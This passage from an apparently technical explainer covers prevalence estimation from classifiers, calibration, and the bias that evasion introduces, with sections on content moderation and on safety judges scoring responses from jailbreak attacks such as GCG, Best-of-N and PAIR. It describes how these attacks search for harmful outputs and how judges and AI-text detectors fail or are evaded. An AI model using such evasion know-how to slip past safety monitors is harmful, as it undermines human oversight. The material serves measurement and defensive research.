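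Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method, using neural networks trained on equal numbers of each class. On artificial data with a true share of 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. On three medical data sets with a true share of 20%, EM estimated 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, and the confusion-matrix method 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. The comparison may favor EM somewhat, because they estimated the confusion matrix on the training data. A network usually looks more accurate on its training data than it is on new items, and overstating J makes the correction too small.

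### Why EM needs calibrated probabilities

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of positives, so that 90% of items scoring 0.90 are positive. EM needs calibrated scores because it uses them to estimate how much more common an item's content is among positives than among negatives. It calculates this ratio by dividing the odds implied by the score by the odds of a positive in the calibration set, so any error in the score makes the ratio wrong.

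Suppose the classifier's odds for every post in the example were twice what they should be, giving scores of about 0.95, 0.57, 0.33, 0.18 and 0.18. EM would then converge to about 35%, twice the earlier estimate. The confusion-matrix method avoids this problem because it doesn't use the scores as probabilities. If the classifier flags too many posts at some threshold, the FPR measured on the calibration set already includes the excess.

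Modern neural networks are often badly calibrated, so analysts usually recalibrate them on held-out gold labels before running EM. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the recalibration method matters. Temperature scaling, the popular method, reduces overconfidence by dividing all of a network's raw outputs by a single number, but it can leave the average probability for a class well above or below that class's true share. Adding an adjustable constant for each class removes most of this bias. With that change, EM outperformed black box shift estimation and a later refinement of it on images of digits, everyday objects and diabetic eye disease.

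Alexandari and colleagues also recommend setting π₀ to the average score on the calibration set instead of the share of positive gold labels. If the two differ, using the share of positive labels makes EM estimate a change in prevalence even when nothing has changed. They prove that using the average score prevents this. They also show that the likelihood is concave, so any local peak is also the global one, which resolves Saerens and colleagues' concern that EM might stop at a local peak.

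### Matching score distributions

A third approach compares whole distributions of scores. The analyst bins the calibration items by score, separately for positives and negatives, and sorts the unlabelled new items into the same bins. The estimated prevalence is the share of positives in the mixture of the two calibration distributions that comes closest to the new distribution.

| Score | Positives in the calibration set | Negatives in the calibration set | New items |
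|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 73.0% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | 16.5% |
| High | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |

Here, a mixture of 10% positives and 90% negatives reproduces the last column exactly, so the estimate is 10%. Real data never match exactly, so the analyst has to choose how to measure the distance between the mixture and the data. HDy uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares in each bin. Its generalization, DyS, allows other measures.

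The adjusted count is the special case with two bins, one on each side of the threshold. With two bins, some mixture fits perfectly whenever the raw count lies between the FPR and the TPR. With more bins, every mixture may fit poorly, which is a sign that the distribution of scores within a class has changed.

### Testing the methods under other kinds of shift

Researchers usually test these methods by drawing samples with different shares of positives from one labelled data set. Since they draw at random within each class, label shift holds by design. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) tests six methods under label shift and under other conditions.

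The experiments used Amazon reviews of books and electronics and counted a review as positive if it gave more than three stars. Each run trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the words in 5,000 reviews, then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. Each setting had ten training sets, with 50 test samples per training set.

The experiments created label shift by varying the share of positives from 2% to 98% in training and from 0% to 100% in the test samples. When the two shares differed by about 80 percentage points, the raw count was wrong by 36 points on average, the adjusted count by 8 to 9, and EM by 3 to 5. The adjusted count occasionally failed badly, always after training on a set with only 2% of one class. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the estimated J was below 0.05, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. The same problem can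 arise when measuring rare harms, because violations typically make up well under 2% of the content on a large platform.

A second experiment varied the product category. The table gives the average error in percentage points for classifiers trained on sets with 50% positive reviews. In the first two columns, the training and test sets had the same mix of books and electronics. In the last two, the classifiers were trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews.

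| Method | Nothing changes | Positives rise to 75% | Electronics to books, still 50% positive | Electronics to books, and positives rise to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 1.4 | 6.8 | 10.7 | 23.1 |
| Average score | 0.9 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 21.3 |
| Adjusted count | 1.8 | 1.9 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
| Adjusted average score | 1.6 | 1.8 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| Score matching (DyS) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 14.2 | 18.8 |
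| EM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.0 | 23.6 |

The second column shows pure label shift, and all four corrected methods are almost perfectly accurate there. In the third, the share of positives has not changed, but EM is off by 20 points. Reviewers of books and of electronics use different words, so the scores within each class have shifted, and EM converts that shift into a change in its estimate of the class mix. The plain average of the scores does best here because it makes no such adjustment. The raw count is also more accurate than the adjusted count, so applying the standard correction would have made the estimate worse.

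A complete switch from one product category to another is an extreme case. In a milder case, the share of books differed by 50 points between training and test data, and the share of positives also rose to 75%. The corrected methods were off by 2 to 4 points, while the raw count and the average score were off by 7 to 11. González and colleagues conclude that the average score is the best choice only when prevalence is unlikely to change much, but an analyst who was sure of that would have little reason to measure prevalence.

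Their third experiment is closer to what happens on a platform when one kind of violation surges. In training, two thirds of the positive reviews were about books. In the test samples, the researchers added or removed positive book reviews and changed nothing else. The FPR therefore stayed the same, but the TPR varied with the share of positives that were about books, because the classifier identified those more reliably. The methods that assume label shift became less accurate. The raw count and the average score became more accurate, but by luck. These two methods would normally have overestimated prevalence when positive book reviews were scarce, but the classifier missed a larger share of the remaining positives, which offset part of the excess.

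González and colleagues also changed the number of stars a review needed to count as positive between training and test, which they call concept shift. The same thing happens in moderation when a platform rewrites a rule but keeps using gold labels from the old version. Every method got worse as the definitions moved further apart. No method could have avoided this, because unlabelled posts contain no information about the new rule.

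The experiments used a simple classifier and shares of positive examples far higher than the prevalence of most harms, so the error sizes won't apply to a platform's estimates. The reversal in the methods' ranking between the second and third columns is more general because it follows from what each method assumes.

### How much a stronger classifier helps

An analyst who doesn't know which assumption holds can reduce the error from choosing the wrong one by using a better classifier. Wu and Resnick showed this with simulated data whose true prevalence they knew. They created a base data set and a target data set of 20,000 items each, and drew up to 2,000 labelled items from the base set for calibration. They kept the score distribution within each class the same across the two data sets in half of the simulations, as under label shift, and kept the calibration curve the same in the other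 half. They estimated the target's prevalence under both assumptions, using score matching for label shift and the average calibrated probability for a stable calibration curve.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming stable scores within each class | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
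| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one the strong classifier's estimate was off by 3 to 7 points and the weak classifier's by 36 to 65.

The two assumptions cause opposite errors when they are wrong. Assuming a stable calibration curve makes the estimate respond too little to changes in the scores. In the last row, the weak classifier's calibrated probabilities ranged only from about 27% to 38%, so no set of scores could have produced an estimate outside that range. Assuming a stable distribution of scores within each class makes the estimate respond too much, because when the two classes have similar scores, only a large change in the class mix can explain even a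 modest shift in the overall distribution. With a perfect classifier, both assumptions would give the same estimate, because every score would reveal the item's label.

This protection depends on the classifier remaining accurate on the items it counts. If writers rework their posts so that the classifier misses them, its accuracy on the calibration set doesn't predict its accuracy on those posts, and neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

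### Toxic comments on three platforms

The same choice affected Wu and Resnick's estimates for real comments. They collected comments on 15,564 news stories from 2022. For each story, they took equal numbers from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube so that a controversial story would not carry more weight on one platform than on another. They scored the comments with the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. For calibration, they used about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Five crowdworkers labelled each of these comments, and the majority label became the gold label.

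Treating the raw scores as probabilities gave estimates far too high on all three platforms, because crowdworkers judged fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 to be toxic. Calibration corrected this, but Wu and Resnick still had to assume that either the distribution of scores within each class or the calibration curve had stayed the same between August 2021 and each week of 2022. The two assumptions gave estimates that differed by much more than the sampling error, so a confidence interval that reflects only sampling error would have missed most of the uncertainty. Towards the end of the year, Twitter appeared less toxic than Reddit under the first assumption and more toxic under the second.

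In May 2022 the Perspective API changed and began to give many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick rescored the calibration comments with the new version, but the estimates that assumed stable scores within each class still dropped sharply at the changeover, while those that assumed a stable calibration curve moved only slightly. People are unlikely to have become much more polite that week, so Wu and Resnick take this as evidence for the stable curve. As a general check, they suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which the two estimates agree.

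The check can miss a large change in the true prevalence if both classifiers are weak. Because a stable curve damps change, their estimates will both stay close to the prevalence at calibration, and so will agree with each other. Wu and Resnick also suggest a more direct test of the assumption, which is to label a second sample from one of the later data sets and see which properties stayed the same.

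### What newer methods improve

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) describes Precise Quantifier, a Bayesian version of score matching. Ordinary score matching treats the calibration distributions as exact, whereas Precise Quantifier estimates them together with the prevalence, so its intervals include the uncertainty from a small calibration set. It also chooses bins that each hold the same number of calibration items, which made it more robust to systematic errors in the scores. The paper reports narrower intervals than those of existing methods, which still contain the true prevalence often enough. The advantage grows with the accuracy of the classifier and with the size of the calibration set relative to the new sample.

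*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, a method meant to replace EM. LEIP first estimates the class mix by counting the classifier's labels for the items it is most confident about. It then goes through the remaining items from most to least confident. For each one, it adjusts the probabilities to the current class mix, assigns the most likely class and updates the mix. A final pass repeats the adjustment for every item. Because LEIP counts only the most likely class instead of averaging the probabilities, it can tolerate scores that are somewhat too high or too low. It consistently beat EM on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, it needs a fairly accurate classifier because it doesn't correct for errors that remain in the labels it counts.

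Both methods keep the central assumption that something within each class stays the same. Zhang and colleagues require this of the content. Igiraneza and colleagues require it only of the scores, which is a weaker condition because content can change without affecting the scores. Rewording violating posts so that they score lower breaks both assumptions. Igiraneza and colleagues tested their method on data including HIV antibody resistance and product reviews. For these two, they varied the share of positives but drew items from fixed labelled collections. The narrow intervals therefore come from tests in which the items within each class did not change.

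## What goes wrong when content is optimized against the classifier?

Evasion is a change to a harmful item that makes the classifier miss it while the item stays harmful. For example, a scammer might reword an advertisement for the same scam until it passes moderation. Evasion lowers the TPR without changing the prevalence, so the label shift assumption no longer holds.

### The bias from outdated error rates

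Let TPR and FPR be the rates from the calibration set, and let TPR′ and FPR′ be the rates on the items that the analyst is now counting. The expected raw count depends on the current rates:

$$q' = p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}' + (1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}'$$

The analyst doesn't know the current rates, so the adjusted count still subtracts the old FPR and divides by the old J. As the number of items grows, the estimate tends to

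$$\frac{p\,(\mathrm{TPR}'-\mathrm{FPR}')+\mathrm{FPR}'-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This equals p if neither rate has changed. If only the TPR has changed, it equals p times the new J divided by the old J.

In the running example, 1% of posts break a rule and the classifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02. Suppose people reword violating posts to evade the classifier, and this halves the TPR to 0.45. Of 100,000 posts, the classifier now marks 450 of the 1,000 violating ones and still marks 1,980 harmless ones. The raw count falls from 2.88% to 2.43%, and the adjusted count, which still assumes a TPR of 0.90, falls from 1% to about 0.49%. A platform that published the adjusted figure would report that violations had roughly halved, although the true rate is still 1%.

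Now suppose that prevalence doubles to 2% over the same period. The classifier marks 900 of the 2,000 violating posts and 1,960 of the 98,000 harmless ones, so the raw count is 2.86% and the adjusted count is about 0.98%. The published figure hardly changes, although twice as many posts break the rule. Whenever J falls by the same factor that prevalence rises, the adjusted count stays about the same.

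| What has happened since calibration | True prevalence | Raw count | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 2.88% | 1.00% |
| Evasion halves the TPR | 1% | 2.43% | 0.49% |
| Evasion halves the TPR and prevalence doubles | 2% | 2.86% | 0.98% |

The analyst can't detect this error from the confidence interval. If the analyst calibrated the classifier on 10,000 random gold labels, the 95% interval around 0.49% runs from about 0.2% to 0.8% and excludes the true value. The interval accounts for chance errors in the rates measured during calibration, but not for later changes in those rates. Labelling more posts with the classifier narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

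Switching to another estimator doesn't solve the problem. The efficient estimator, which keeps the old precision, gives 0.86% when evasion halves the TPR and 0.99% when prevalence also doubles. It stays near 1% in both cases because it responds weakly to any change in the raw count, including one caused by a real increase in harm.

### When optimization inflates the count

A higher FPR raises the estimate. If the FPR in the example rises from 2% to 3% and nothing else changes, the adjusted count is about 2.1%, more than twice the true prevalence. Nearly all the posts are harmless, so a one-point rise in the FPR adds 990 marked posts in every 100,000, almost as many as the 1,000 that break the rule.

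The kind of selection that *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes can raise the FPR much further. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02. A tester draws ten independent responses to each request and keeps one that the judge marks as harmful, if there is one. The same judge then marks about 25% of the kept responses as harmful, which gives an adjusted count of 26.5%, but only 8% are actually harmful. The judge's FPR on the kept responses is about 19% because the tester's selection favors responses that the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

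Sometimes the people who supply the data gain from a higher count. In US Medicare, payments can depend on the diagnoses on a patient's record, which gives those who are paid a reason to "upcode", or report more conditions or more serious ones than patients have. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) uses upcoding as a case study and shows that data on the reported decisions can only partly determine how strongly each party games the system. The data can still rank the parties by their tendency to game, but only under strong assumptions, including that gaming explains all the differences in their behavior. Under that assumption, a provider that reported more illness because its staff diagnosed patients more thoroughly would wrongly appear to be gaming the system.

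A fall in the TPR and a rise in the FPR can also offset each other. If evasion halves the TPR in the running example while the FPR drifts from 2% to about 2.45%, the raw count is still 2.88% and the adjusted count is still 1%. The estimate is correct only by luck, so a stable estimate is not evidence that the error rates are stable.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

There is a provable limit to how well any algorithm can infer the classifier's new error rates from the new posts.

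Let N be the distribution of content among harmless posts, and let G be the distribution among violating posts before any evasion. An honest population, meaning one in which nobody evades, has the distribution (1 − p)N + pG. Now suppose that people rewrite a randomly chosen share e of the violating posts so that they have the same distribution as harmless posts, although they still break the rule. The violating posts then have the distribution (1 − e)G + eN, and the whole population has the distribution

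$$(1-p)N+p\,[(1-e)G+eN]=[1-p(1-e)]\,N+p(1-e)\,G$$

The right-hand side is the distribution of a population with prevalence p(1 − e) and no disguised posts. If 2% of posts break the rule and half of those are disguised, the unlabelled posts have exactly the same distribution as in a population where 1% break the rule and none are disguised.

Any estimator that uses only the unlabelled posts and the old calibration set will therefore produce the same distribution of estimates for both populations. The distances from any estimate to the two true prevalences, p and p(1 − e), add up to at least pe, so the average error must be at least pe/2 for at least one of the populations. In this example, that is half a percentage point. Collecting more posts doesn't lower this minimum.

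The proof assumes that a violating post can match a harmless one in everything the estimator uses. If the estimator uses only classifier scores, the two posts need only have the same scores, and their text can still differ enough for a reviewer to tell them apart. If it uses the text, it may still lack context that a reviewer would check. For example, the same advertisement, with an ordinary description and a link, could come from an honest shop or a fraudulent one.

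Even if the texts differ, the analyst has to know what the difference means. A new slang term that appears in one post in a hundred might be a joke or a code word for a drug, and counting its uses won't show which.

Statisticians call a general form of this problem mixture proportion estimation. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) defines the task as estimating how much of a mixture comes from one component, given samples of that component and of the mixture. Here the known component is harmless posts, and the analyst has no sample of violating posts in their current form. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows why the task has no unique answer without further assumptions. Given any split that fits the data, the analyst can move some of the known component into the unknown one and get another split that fits equally well.

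The standard way out is to assume irreducibility, which means that the unknown component contains no hidden portion of the known one. For violating posts, this says that no share of them is distributed like harmless posts. Evasion of the kind in the proof breaks exactly this assumption. If the violating posts met it before the evasion, the formula that Zhu and colleagues give for the largest possible share of harmless posts becomes

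$$(1-p)+p\,e=1-p(1-e)$$

Methods that rely on irreducibility treat this largest possible share as the true one, so they give a prevalence of p(1 − e), however much data is used. Irreducibility can also fail without an adversary. In radiation detection, one of the paper's examples, background radiation can cover all the energies that a source of interest emits.

Zhu and colleagues also show that outside knowledge can restore a unique answer. For moderation, it would be enough to know the highest probability that a post in some group is harmless. An analyst would normally have to learn that probability from gold labels on current posts, and it is hard to measure when the harm is rare. In the example with 2% prevalence, about one in a hundred posts that look harmless breaks the rule, so reviewers would have to read thousands of them to estimate that share well.

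### Adversarial classification

The proof shows how far evasion could bias a count, but not how much evasion to expect. Research on adversarial classification treats the amount as depending on what an adversary gains and loses by evading. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering and similar tasks as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains when a malicious item passes as innocent and loses something with each change to the item. A rational adversary therefore leaves alone any item that already passes. If the classifier would catch an item, the adversary finds the change that would get it through with the smallest loss, and makes that change only if the loss is less than the gain. Spammers, for instance, won't alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

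This model translates directly into error rates. Let r be the share of previously caught items for which evasion is worth the cost. Then

$$\mathrm{TPR}'=\mathrm{TPR}\,(1-r)$$

and the FPR stays the same, because the adversary changes only malicious items. The running example, in which the TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.45, corresponds to an r of one half.

Dalvi and colleagues distinguish optimization against a classifier from concept drift, in which the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. The distinction matters for calibration because error rates measured last month may still be roughly right under ordinary drift, but may change soon after the platform deploys the classifier if people are responding to it. Rates measured before deployment describe posts whose writers had no reason yet to avoid the classifier.

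Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, ask where such a contest ends. They describe the population as a mixture

$$f(x)=p_1f_1(x)+p_2f_2(x)$$

in which f₁ is the distribution of good items and f₂ the distribution of bad ones. The adversary can transform f₂. They assume that over a short period the shares p₁ and p₂ stay fixed. This is the reverse of label shift, which lets the shares change and holds the two distributions fixed. When a raw count falls, an analyst who assumes label shift concludes that bad items have become rarer, while one who uses this model concludes that they have become harder to recognize.

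The simulation of the game used items with six numerical attributes. The adversary chose a transformation, and the classifier then adapted to it as well as possible. When changes carried no penalty, the adversary's average gain was the share of bad items that the classifier missed, so the TPR is 1 minus that gain.

| Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | TPR without evasion | TPR when changes are free |
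|---|---|---|
| Equal | 81% | 50% |
| Twice as high | 69% | 16% |
| Ten times as high | 39% | 2% |

The TPR fell this far even though the classifier could respond to the transformation. A classifier that avoids false alarms has to let through anything that resembles a good item, so the adversary benefits from making bad items resemble good ones. No transformation available to the adversary made the distributions of good and bad items identical, but in the last row an approximate match got 98% of bad items through.

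The outcome changed when rewriting an item reduced its value to the adversary. When each unit of change removed a fifth of that value, the best transformation the search found raised the adversary's gain by less than 6%. These simulations used artificial data, so the percentages don't carry over to a platform. But the simulations do suggest that the TPR depends heavily on how much value an item loses when it is rewritten, which an analyst may not be able to observe.

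Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, criticize these games for assuming that each side knows the other's payoffs. They instead give the classifier a probability distribution over the adversary's payoffs, simulate many possible adversaries, and use the share that choose a given change as the probability of that change. An analyst could apply the same idea to a count. If the raw count in the running example is 2.43% and the analyst believes that r lies between 30% and 60%, the prevalence lies between about 0.7% and 1.3%. But that range comes from the analyst's beliefs about r, which cannot be checked against the raw count.

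### Strategic classification

In adversarial classification, only people who create malicious items respond to the classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) lets everyone respond. One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects people. The other, the Contestant, sees the classifier and may alter an input at a cost. The Contestant gets 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, so it alters an input only if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2.

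The paper gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. If the school starts using the number of books in admissions, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

On a social platform, writers of harmless posts also have a reason to reword them if the classifier flags them by mistake. Someone who writes about suicide prevention may avoid the word "suicide" to keep the post up. Such rewording lowers the FPR, just as rewording violating posts lowers the TPR. Suppose that in the running example the writers of half of all flagged posts, harmless and violating alike, reword them to pass. The raw count falls from 2.88% to 1.44%, which is below the old FPR of 2%, so the adjusted count is negative, at −0.64%. If the platform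 replaces negative estimates with zero, it will report no violations even though 1% of its posts are violating.

Hardt and colleagues look for classifiers that remain accurate after people respond to them. They give an efficient, nearly optimal method for "separable" costs, which depend on one value assigned to the starting point and another to the end point, as when the cost is the price of the extra books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is intractable (NP-hard). They tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

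Such a classifier would catch more spam, but it wouldn't make old error rates valid. The method is designed for high overall accuracy, which doesn't determine how the remaining errors divide between misses and false alarms. An analyst who wants to count violations needs the TPR and FPR after people have responded to the classifier, and can't get them from a calibration set collected before deployment.

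Researchers now often treat strategic classification as part of performative prediction, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) does. Performative prediction covers cases in which deploying a model changes the data it later faces. A platform that regularly retrains its classifier is in this situation, because writers can respond to each new version.

### Is "adversarial quantification" an established field?

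Adversarial quantification would mean estimating prevalence when someone can change the items in response to the classifier. No established research literature goes by that name. The established field is quantification, also known as learning to quantify or supervised prevalence estimation. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a shared challenge for the field, lists past research on corrections for biased counts, specialized learning methods, and ways of evaluating them. It gives sentiment, networks and data streams as applications, and doesn't mention adversaries.

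González and colleagues come closer in their comparison of methods under different kinds of shift. They mention earlier experiments on "adversarial shift", in which some of the images in a sample carry changes that are invisible to people but confuse a neural network. They leave it out of their tests because they regard it as specific to images, although people can also alter text to mislead a classifier. They also point out that every correction they know of assumes the distribution of content within each class stays fixed, and that no general method reliably identifies which kind of shift has occurred.

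Research on adversarial and strategic classification models people who adapt to the classifier, but its goal is to label individual items correctly. More accurate labels don't guarantee a more accurate prevalence estimate, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out. Analysts estimating prevalence under evasion therefore have to combine results from fields that developed for different purposes.

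### Does a falling count mean less harm?

People's responses to a classifier sometimes change the true label, although strategic classification in its original form assumes they never do. When people switch to harmless content, the adjusted count can't distinguish this improvement from gaming any better than the raw count can. Suppose the writers of half the violating posts in the running example switch to ordinary harmless posts. Prevalence falls to 0.5%, the raw count to 2.44% and the adjusted count to 0.50%. If evasion halves the TPR instead, prevalence stays at 1%, but the raw count falls to 2.43% and the adjusted count to 0.49%. The published figures would be almost the same in both cases.

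The adjusted count is accurate after this improvement because the replacements are typical harmless posts. But people who tone down an abusive post may produce one that follows the rules and that the classifier still flags. If the classifier flags 30% of these posts, the adjusted count is about 0.66%, so it understates how much the platform has improved.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) connects gaming and improvement to the kinds of shift in the previous section. If people change only features that cause the outcome, and unobserved causes are unrelated to those features, the result is covariate shift, in which the mix of content changes but content of a given kind is as likely to be harmful as before. Gaming changes that likelihood too, because it changes how items look but not their labels.

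Suppose a platform carries 1,000 posts a day of a kind that breaks the rule 1% of the time. The writers of 500 other posts, 90% of which break the rule, rewrite them to look like this kind. If the rewriting makes these posts as likely to be harmless as the ones they resemble (improvement), the 1,500 posts contain about 15 violations. If it changes only how the posts look (gaming), they contain about 460, with 10 from the original posts and 450 from the rewritten ones. An analyst who assumes covariate shift, meaning that posts that look like this still break the rule 1% of the time, will report about 15 in both cases.

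We can't always infer from a classifier's design whether writers will game it or improve their content. Miller and colleagues show that even a classifier that uses only a feature with no effect on the true label can lead to improvement, if the easiest way to change that feature also changes something that does affect the label. For example, a filter for words common in scams might lead to improvement if writers found it easier to sell something legitimate than to describe the scam without those words.

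Classifiers may hold up better if they use only features that cause the outcome they predict. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, consider a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay. Income may affect repayment directly, while education may only be associated with it through social background. They prove that a classifier using only causal features can make no errors after people adapt, provided that people are willing to make large enough changes and unobserved factors matter only in a limited range of cases. They tested the theory on synthetic data. A causal moderation classifier would have to respond to whatever makes a post harmful and ignore the vocabulary that usually accompanies it, so that writers could change the classification only by removing the harm.

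An ambiguous fall occurred in academic writing, where researchers have used the frequency of certain words to estimate how much scientific text comes from language models. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) examined abstracts submitted to the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became less common from about April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly identified them as typical of ChatGPT. Other words that ChatGPT favors, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. An analyst could therefore have concluded that the use of language models was rising or falling, depending on which of these words they tracked.

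Geng and Trotta think that authors probably kept using the models but avoided the words that might reveal it. Another group of researchers attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a drop caused by a new model would have come later. Under either explanation, the words now identify a smaller share of the text that models helped to write, so prevalence estimates based on them are biased in the same way.

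They recommend tracking common words, which are less likely to arouse suspicion. This may work for longer if fewer writers hear of it. By their count, their paper singling out "significant" had 11 citations, while two papers singling out "intricate" had 87 and 58.

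## How far do error rates move in practice?

The bias in an adjusted count depends on how much the TPR and FPR have changed since calibration. Researchers can measure that change if they have gold labels for both the old and new items. They have these labels for some LLM judges, and partial labels for detectors of AI-written text. Error rates in both areas have changed by tens of percentage points, in several cases without anyone trying to evade the classifier.

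### Safety judges on attacked models

Developers usually validate safety judges on ordinary harmful and harmless responses, where the judges' verdicts closely match people's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on responses that attacks drew from models. It took a random sample of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of 400, and used five attacks on four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. Best-of-N collects up to 10,000 responses to a request and keeps the one that a judge scores as most likely to be harmful. PAIR uses a second model to revise the request based on feedback from the attacked model and a judge. Direct prompting and GCG normally use a judge only to score the result.

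StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, first scored every response. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses it had marked as harmful, on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

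People judged 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these shares as 78% and 22%, but the two are swapped, since 5,205 of 6,642 is 78%. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, which is consistent with most of them being harmless. StrongREJECT's precision on these responses was therefore about 22%.

The researchers then tested four other judges, Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3, on 2,746 of the labelled responses. Half the responses for each pairing of attack and model were harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On balanced data, J is 2 × accuracy − 1, so J is 0.14 at 57% accuracy and 0.06 at 53%. Correcting the raw count multiplies its variance by about 50 in the first case and 280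 in the second, even if the analyst knows the error rates exactly.

Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. On responses to direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma. Each combination averaged only about 137 responses, so random guessing could easily score 45%. But an analyst who measured error rates on one model's responses would have had little reason to trust them on the other's.

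Moving the threshold would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

Using several judges didn't solve the problem either, because the judges often made the same mistakes. On some requests they were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on responses that all the other judges had got wrong.

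### What the selection of responses hides

In this study, people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, because most of the others were plain refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. The labels therefore exclude any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so they are not enough to calculate its TPR.

The other four judges would probably have lower FPRs on unselected responses. Suppose a model gives 9,800 harmless responses and StrongREJECT wrongly marks 200 of them. If a second judge wrongly marks 150 of those 200 and 46 of the other 9,600, its FPR is 75% on the labelled responses but 2% on all the harmless ones. The 75% figure describes how well the second judge can check StrongREJECT's positives, but an analyst adjusting a count over all responses needs the 2% figure.

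The definition of harm may also explain part of the disagreement. The labellers rated whether the model tried to comply, so a response with instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A judge that tests for usable information would mark some of those responses as harmless. The study tested no defences, and its four judges come from papers published in 2024, so its results don't show how a judge built on a current frontier model would perform.

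The researchers suggest restricting tests to requests that judges handle well. On the 41 of 100 requests that judges handled best, average accuracy was 70%, or a J of 0.4 on balanced data. The restriction makes attacks easier to compare, but the prevalence of harm may differ between these requests and the rest. The 70% may also be optimistic, because the researchers ranked the requests by the judges' accuracy on them.

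### How false positives accumulate

Safety tests usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge marks at least one response as harmful. If a model gives n independent harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-\mathrm{FPR})^n$$

With an FPR of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for a single response, 10% for ten and 63% for 100. With 100 responses per request, an attack that never drew a harmful response would appear to succeed on about 63 requests out of 100. For 10,000 responses, the most collected with Best-of-N in the study, the FPR would have to be below about one in 200,000 to keep the chance of a false alarm under 5%.

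False alarms accumulate more slowly if they are concentrated on a few requests. Suppose the judge's average FPR is still 1%, but all its errors fall on ten of the 100 requests, where it wrongly marks one response in ten. After 100 tries, it will almost certainly have marked a response to each of those ten requests and none to the other 90, so the false success rate is about 10%. For a given average FPR, differences between requests can therefore only lower the false success rate below what the formula gives.

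In either case, the TPR and FPR for single responses are the wrong rates for correcting a success rate over requests. The analyst needs to know how often the whole procedure, with its full number of tries, counts a request as a success when none of the responses was harmful. Measuring this requires gold labels on many responses per request, which is expensive when an attack makes thousands of tries.

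*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In the case the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. That reversal is good evidence that false alarms can determine which attack looks strongest, but the corrected rates are not estimates of prevalence. For single responses, the harmful share is the flagged share times the precision, divided by the TPR, which this study could not measure.

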